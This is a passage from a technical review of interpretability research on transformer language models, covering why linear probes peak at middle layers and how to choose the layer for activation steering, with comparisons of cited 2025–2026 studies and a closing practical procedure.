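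Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, draws the opposite practical lesson from the same theory. The thesis uses Evo, a 32-layer DNA model, to predict whether bacteria resist an antibiotic. Effective rank rose to about 1,600 by layers 9 and 10, then fell sharply at layer 11. The largest activations also jumped there, a few token vectors became much longer than the others, and extreme values appeared more often at the first token.

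Artificial sequences, such as one letter repeated thousands of times, produced the same jump, so the jump doesn't depend on genetic content. Tai concluded that embeddings should come from just before the compression and took all of them from layer 10.

This doesn't show that layer 10 gives the best predictions. Tai chose it for its geometry and because results varied more between random seeds from layer 11 on, then used it in every resistance experiment. Tai reports no comparison of accuracy at layers 10 and 11. Layer 10 of 32 is about 31% of the way through the model, inside the range where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found their peaks, so its position doesn't favour either account.

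The choice makes sense for these features. One of Tai's two methods summarises a genome by statistics over its tokens, such as the average, minimum and maximum, and a single extreme token can determine the maximum. Rounding errors are also larger for large values in the bf16 format that Evo uses. Both problems are smaller for a probe on the last token of an ordinary text.

### Three rival explanations

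There are three other explanations for the middle peak. All of them allow a rise followed by a fall, so the peak alone doesn't favour any of them. They differ in which factors should shift the peak to an earlier or later layer.

| Explanation | What should move the peak |
|---|---|
| Compression | Removing the massive activation |
| Intrinsic dimension | Changing the set of texts, but not the concept |
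| Stages of inference | Choosing a simpler or a more abstract concept |
| Late specialisation | Changing the training objective, or making the concept the next token |

Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found that in transformers trained on proteins and images, the intrinsic dimension of the inputs' representations rose in the first layers and then fell. Semantic information was highest around the end of this first peak, and they proposed choosing a layer where intrinsic dimension reaches a relative minimum.

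Unlike token similarity, this quantity describes differences between inputs, and it requires no labels. But it gives one profile for a whole set of texts, so it can't explain why two concepts in the same texts would be easiest to read at different layers. It's also uncertain whether a minimum or a peak would mark the best layer, since the abstraction-phase study associates the useful middle layers of language models with a peak in dimension.

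**Stages of inference.** Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well. From this and other measurements they propose four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenisation joins neighbouring tokens into words and names.
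2. Feature engineering builds up information about the text, with little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling, from about halfway, turns that information into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening removes features that are no longer useful and settles the prediction.

On this view, probe accuracy should rise through the second stage and fall once later layers start to remove features. It should peak earlier for simple properties of words than for abstract ones. Neither compression nor intrinsic dimension predicts this order. Lad and colleagues found that neurons which lower the probability of particular tokens become common near the last layers, and these neurons may cause the decline. If they remove the features that probes need, switching them off should keep probes accurate in late layers.

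The stages are still a hypothesis. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy, and their evidence that probes improve during the second stage comes largely from other researchers' experiments. The stages also don't determine a single best depth for probing. Hoang and colleagues' probes peaked at about 30% of the model's depth, perhaps because finding a matching key takes few steps.

**Late specialisation.** The last layers may specialise in the training objective at the expense of other tasks. If so, the best layer for probing should be later when the probe's task is closer to that objective, even if token similarity and entropy stay the same.

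Prompting allows a test without retraining. Some methods ask a language model to sum up a text in one word and use the vector from which it would predict that word, so the next token is a summary of the text. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that, with prompts of this kind, the second-to-last layer was best or close to it for judging whether sentences mean the same thing, in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The last layer was still worse, so some specialisation remains with these prompts.

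Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Odonnat and colleagues probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it on the target task. Probe accuracy on images unlike the model's original training data rose and then fell with depth before fine-tuning, but rose all the way to the last layers afterwards.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites a middle peak in networks trained to colour black-and-white images, so the pattern isn't limited to next-token prediction. Odonnat and colleagues found that even in image models whose final layers usually do best, the best layer moved earlier as they corrupted the test images more heavily. These results suggest that how much the training task differs from the probe's task matters more than whether the model is autoregressive.

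Models trained to produce embeddings should then do best at their last layer, but the evidence is mixed. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) varied the layer that supplies token vectors for document search. One model scored highest at its last layer, by more than 2.5 points. Two others did best earlier, at layer 28 of 36 and layer 20 of 28, though the scores of the smaller of these two hardly changed with depth.

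Late specialisation is the best supported of these explanations for why probes get worse towards the last layer, because the best layer moved when experiments changed the objective or the prompt. It doesn't explain why accuracy rises before the peak. For a probe on the last token, part of that rise must come from attention bringing in information from earlier tokens. This mixing also tends to make tokens more alike, so it can increase both similarity and accuracy before the peak.

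## Whether collapse theory predicts the best layer for steering

Collapse theory gives almost no guidance on which layer to choose for the usual steering method, which adds the same vector at every position, although it is clear about what averaging across tokens does. The theory might be relevant because steering, unlike probing, depends on more than whether a concept can be found at one layer. The later layers also have to turn the added vector into a different output, and averaging tokens is part of what they do.

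### What averaging does to an added vector

Let $c$ be a column with a 1 for each token position that receives the steering vector and a 0 for every other position. Steering changes $X$ to $X + \alpha\,c v^\top$. If the attention weights $A$ stay as they were, and $W = W_V W_O$, a head's output becomes

$$A(X + \alpha\,c v^\top)W = AXW + \alpha\,(Ac)(v^\top W).$$

If we add the steering vector at every position, $c$ is a column of ones, and $Ac = c$ because each row of $A$ sums to one. Every token's output then shifts by the full $\alpha\,v^\top W$, however the head distributes its attention. The steering vector is part of the component that all tokens share, which averaging does not shrink.

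If only token $s$ receives the vector, $Ac$ is column $s$ of the attention matrix, and token $i$ receives a fraction $a_{is}$ of the vector. In the earlier 16-token example, where each layer moves every token halfway to the average, the steered token holds 53% of the vector after one layer and each of the others holds 3%. After ten layers, every token holds about 6%.

With residual connections, a vector added at every position before layer $l$ reaches the end of the network as

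$$\alpha\, v^\top (I + W_l)(I + W_{l+1}) \cdots (I + W_L),$$

where $W_k$ is the sum of $W_V W_O$ over the heads of layer $k$. This product contains no attention weights. The tokens could be almost identical at one layer and very different at another, and the result would be the same. In this simplified network, token similarity therefore can't make one layer better than another for steering at every position.

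Heavy attention to the first token could matter for steering at a single position. If every head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, at most 10% of a vector added elsewhere can pass through each head to other positions. Steering the last prompt token depends less on this transfer, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token's own residual stream.

### What the derivation leaves out

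Real attention weights change when a researcher steers. With the vector at every position, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes, before scaling,

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + \alpha\,v^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + (\text{terms without } j).$$

The terms without $j$ cancel in the softmax, as they did in the proof of the 2021 theorem. The new term that remains is the same for every token $i$, so steering draws the attention of all tokens towards the same targets. If $\alpha$ is large enough, this term outweighs the original scores and all tokens attend in nearly the same way. Very strong steering might therefore cause some token similarity of its own. (Rotary position embeddings make the scores depend on distance too, so the cancellation is then only approximate.)

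Adding a vector at a single token changes that token's key, and therefore how much attention the token receives. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a suitable change to one token's vector gives a head exactly the same output as adding an extra token to the prompt would. The change has to adjust both the key and the value. The proof covers only one layer, holds the rest of the context fixed, and uses a specially constructed vector.

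They then tested ordinary steering directions on a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often gave much of the control of steering the whole answer, and it damaged general abilities less. The first generated words become part of the context, so they can keep influencing the answer after the steering stops. The 6% in the averaging example is therefore a poor estimate of what one-token steering can do.

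A constant vector is also only a rough imitation of a written instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how prompts change a model's internal vectors and found that the size of the change varies strongly with token position. In some layers, the prompts had almost no new effect except at the first few tokens of the question.

The formula also leaves out MLPs, which can amplify or cancel the vector, and normalisation, which shrinks everything else in the stream when the added vector is long. It includes the value and output matrices but doesn't specify their entries. Without knowing what these matrices do to $v$, one can't calculate which starting layer gives the strongest effect.

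### Steering early or late

A steering vector added in an early layer passes through many later layers, which can build on it but can also distort it. It reaches the output almost intact if added late, but few layers are then left to act on it. The residual stream also usually has a larger norm in late layers, so a vector of the same norm changes its direction less.

*Stories in Space* (2026) gives an example of the early problem. The researchers first steered with a probe's weights at a single layer, which they chose because probes were nearly at their best there, but the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the effect appeared at the steered layer and faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output.

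*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models can actively correct for steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, this resistance was easier to interpret when steering was applied at layer 33 than at layer 50. One hypothesis is that steering at layer 33 leaves more layers to process the disturbance, but the researchers chose that layer partly because it gave clearer results.

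Spreading the steering vector over many layers partly avoids the need to choose a single layer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* varied the steering strength across depth along a bell-shaped curve. This improved honesty more than single-layer steering did in six of seven models.

### Readable layers and steerable layers

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotions such as joy and anger in three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer, they trained a probe and steered the model, then used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text.

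| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layer 27 is the last of the Qwen model's 28 layers, which are numbered from 0. Steering towards joy there had no more effect than adding a random vector of the same length.

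The paper's headline 26-fold gap is between steering at four middle layers and steering at layer 27 alone. When steering one layer at a time, layer 18 had about seven times the effect of layer 27, though even layer 18's confidence interval just included zero. A larger sweep supports the pattern more firmly. Steering had almost no effect at either end of the network, and the effect peaked between layers 17 and 20 for all three emotions tested.

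Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer is an "architectural invariant", always between 48% and 74% of depth. Three models are too few to establish this, because three points placed at random along the network would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. The location of MiniCPM's peak is also uncertain, because steering four middle layers towards joy had no detectable effect.

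They propose that the steering effect at layer $l$ is proportional to

$$\max(0,\ \text{probe accuracy} - \theta)\times\max(0,\ \text{layers remaining} - \tau).$$

This formula captures the trade-off, because the concept has to be present and there have to be layers left to use it. It put the peak at the right layer in Qwen and one layer off in Phi-4, but nine layers too early in MiniCPM. The two successes are weaker evidence than they look, because $\theta$ and $\tau$ were fitted separately for each model, which gives the formula two adjustable numbers for each peak.

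In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found an even wider gap in Gemma-2-2B, a text model with 26 layers. A probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. Steering worked best at layers 22 to 24, far later than the band that Wang and colleagues propose.

The tasks probably explain the difference. Billa steered the model towards one-word answers, such as "9" or "Spanish". A vector that already points towards the answer's output direction needs little further processing. Billa therefore chose the layer by measuring how often the logit lens already gave the right answer there. Across layers, this accuracy correlated with the steering effect at 0.63 to 0.92. Both rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth.

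Choosing the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect in four of five groups of tasks. For geography questions, this method chose layer 25 instead of the best layer, 22, and gave only 0.1% of the best possible effect. The method also requires a single correct token, which a behaviour such as flattery doesn't have.

The best layers for probing and steering are sometimes close together. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) measured the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering in speech recognition models. The correlation was 0.64 for age in HuBERT, where the two best layers were adjacent, but only 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper.

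*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, although probing peaked at layer 8. In the other, steering was more than twice as strong at layers 8 to 10 as at layers 5 to 7. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the best steering layer.

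Probe accuracy often varies too little between layers to help choose one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a probe's score for any one concept varied by at most 0.04 across the last five-eighths of the network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Choosing layers by geometry

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to choose a steering layer without first testing any layers. They steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the probability the models gave to the yes-or-no answer that fits the trait. For one trait in Llama-8B, steering at early layers hardly changed this probability, steering at layer 15 raised it, and steering at some other layers lowered it below its level without steering.

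The table gives the averages over the six traits when each method chose a single layer. TopoSteer is their own method, in two versions.

| Model | No steering | Most separable layer | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
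| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

On Qwen-3B, steering at the most separable layer was worse than steering at a random layer, and worse than not steering. On Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, it was also slightly worse than steering at a random layer. The choice of layer made little difference on Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B.

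The methods start from the same data, which are pairs of inputs that differ in whether they show the trait. Each pair gives a displacement, the difference between its two vectors, and the average displacement is the steering vector. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds two scores. One is separability, the share of the variation along the steering direction that lies between the two groups:

$$D = \frac{B}{B + W},$$

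where $B$ is the variation between the groups and $W$ is the variation within them. The other is the average cosine similarity between the individual displacements and the steering vector.

For each layer, TopoSteer treats the displacements as a cloud of points and connects them all with the shortest possible network of straight lines. It then selects the layer with the longest network. Before building the networks, it standardises each coordinate of the vectors so that layers with large values aren't selected automatically.

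The two methods can rank layers in opposite order. Suppose $B$ and $W$ are equal at one layer, so $D$ is 0.5. If a second layer has the same group averages but twice the spread within each group, $W$ is four times as large, $D$ falls to 0.2, and the network of lines doubles in length. Separability therefore ranks the first layer higher, while TopoSteer ranks the second higher.

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem establishes this reversal, but it doesn't show that a wider cloud is better for steering, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Moving every displacement by the same amount leaves the network's length unchanged, so the score doesn't depend directly on the steering vector. Separation between the groups affects the score only through the standardisation, where more separation lowers it. All else equal, TopoSteer would therefore give the highest score to a layer where the steering vector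 is zero.

The results are mixed too. Over budgets of one, two and three layers, the standard version beat LayerNavigator in seven of 15 comparisons, lost seven and tied one. The unit-length version, which first scales every displacement to length one, won ten and lost four. This scaling removes differences in length, although the paper's case for TopoSteer is that those lengths matter.

The choice made a large difference for conscientiousness in Qwen-3B. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and reached 84.9%. A vector added that late may shift the balance between "yes" and "no" by a similar amount for every question. That could correct a general bias towards one answer without making the model behave more conscientiously.

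*Sweep Less, Steer More* reaches a much more favourable conclusion about separability. Its measure, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction, divided by the spread within the groups. For groups of equal size, $D = d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so both papers tested the same rule, apart from differences in scaling.

The test covered five behaviours in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. The best of the three layers with the highest $d'$ gave 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. For free-form answers, the best of the top three gave a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens were used to compute the vectors.

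Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. *Sweep Less, Steer More* considered only layers 10 to 31 and tuned the strength separately at each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues considered every layer and kept the strength at 1, a value that may not have suited some separable layers. But *Sweep Less, Steer More* didn't compare its choices with random layers from the same range, so some of its success may come from leaving out the early layers. Separability looks useful for shortlisting layers, but not reliable enough to choose one without testing it.

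### Best layers change with concept, model and input

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied why the same steering vector can push the output the right way for one input and the wrong way for another. They calculated the directions in which a small change to the vector has the largest effect on the output. These directions depend mainly on the Jacobian of all the later layers, which varies between inputs.

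These sensitive directions made up only 1% to 5% of an ordinary steering vector's squared length. Removing them improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons. So the input-dependent effects come from everything the later layers compute, not just averaging.

They also report the best layer for each task when they use only the least sensitive part of the steering vector. The percentages are the share of inputs that moved in the wrong direction.

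| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting misconceptions | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The table exaggerates the differences, because Azizi and colleagues tried only three layers per task, and often a different three. In Mistral, for example, they tried layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal but 19, 20 and 21 for misconceptions, so the best layers could not have matched. Llama allows a fairer comparison, because they tried layers 10 and 20 for both respectful replies and refusal. Layer 20 worked better than layer 10 for respectful replies, but worse for refusal.

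Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, also found that the best layer depends on the concept and the steering strength. Many combinations of layer and strength worked well for some concepts, but only a narrow range worked for others. When they guided the search by how closely the displacements at the last prompt token agreed in direction, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best result.

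The best layer can change from one question to the next. *Where to Steer* (2026) trained a predictor to choose a layer for each input. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended this to sets of layers in two 8-billion-parameter models. For six personality traits, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question. In all 12 tests, a question's best set worked better on that question than the best set for another question with the same correct answer.

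Most of this benefit is hard to obtain in practice. Their predictor achieved 93% of the best possible improvement in Llama but 66% in Aya. A simpler method used one fixed set of layers when a classifier predicted that the trait's answer was "yes" and another when it predicted "no". This method did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons when both had the same safeguards against oversteering. Knowing which answer to steer towards mattered more than choosing layers separately for each question.

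The effective layers were also close together in the middle of the network, and their steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.65. Several layers can therefore partly substitute for each other, which may explain why it often isn't necessary to find the exact best layer.

### What collapse could explain

Token similarity and matrix entropy depend on the text and the layer, but not on which concept a researcher wants to steer. Before steering, a given prompt produces the same token matrix whether the researcher plans to steer refusal or politeness. The collapse profile therefore cannot by itself explain any difference in the best layer between concepts.

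The experiments use different prompts for different concepts, so their profiles may differ. But entropy drops at similar depths for maths problems, code and web text, so this drop is unlikely to explain why the best steering layers for two behaviours in Llama are ten layers apart. Collapse could still help set limits that all concepts share, such as a band of middle layers where steering tends to work.

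No published study seems to have directly tested even this weaker idea, for example by correlating token similarity, token deviation or the matrix entropy of a prompt with the effect of steering across layers.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) comes closest to testing whether collapse theory predicts the best layer for steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared several geometric measures with the effect of steering in six models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with the steering effect was 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, which leaves mainly the comparison between layers.

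They also measured the intrinsic dimension of the displacements, which is at least related to compression. Its correlation was only 0.33 after the same adjustment and 0.07 when they instead removed differences between layers. But displacements are differences between inputs, not between the tokens of one text.

Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Robertson and colleagues, found that steering worked better where the individual displacements agreed in direction. The unit-length version of TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where the displacements disagree, so its success on Qwen-3B is hard to reconcile with the other two studies.

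A proper test of the collapse account would steer several concepts on the same prompts at every layer, with the strength tuned each time. It would compare the results with token similarity at those layers, excluding the first token and any others with extremely long vectors. Steering at one position and steering at all positions should be separate conditions, because the derivation predicts that attention patterns matter much more when steering at one position.

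### A practical way to choose a layer

The evidence supports a short search for each new concept and model:

1. **Make a shortlist.** Compute the steering vector at every layer from matched pairs of inputs. Leave out the earliest layers, and rank the rest by $d'$ or by how well the displacements agree. Keep the top three.
2. **Add a safeguard.** Include one or two other layers between about half and three-quarters of the way through the network, in case separability misleads as it did on Qwen-3B. If the goal is a particular one-word answer, also include the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy.
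3. **Test several strengths at each layer.** Use prompts that played no part in building the vector, and compare the results with no steering and with a random vector of the same length.
4. **Judge the behaviour itself.** Score free-form answers if the model will have to write them. Count how many inputs move the wrong way, and check that general abilities remain intact.
5. **Adjust the method if needed.** If the effect fades in later layers, spread the vector over several layers. If steering damages the answers, try it at the last prompt token only.
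6. **Confirm the choice on fresh prompts.** The layer that wins a search usually looks somewhat better in that search than it really is.
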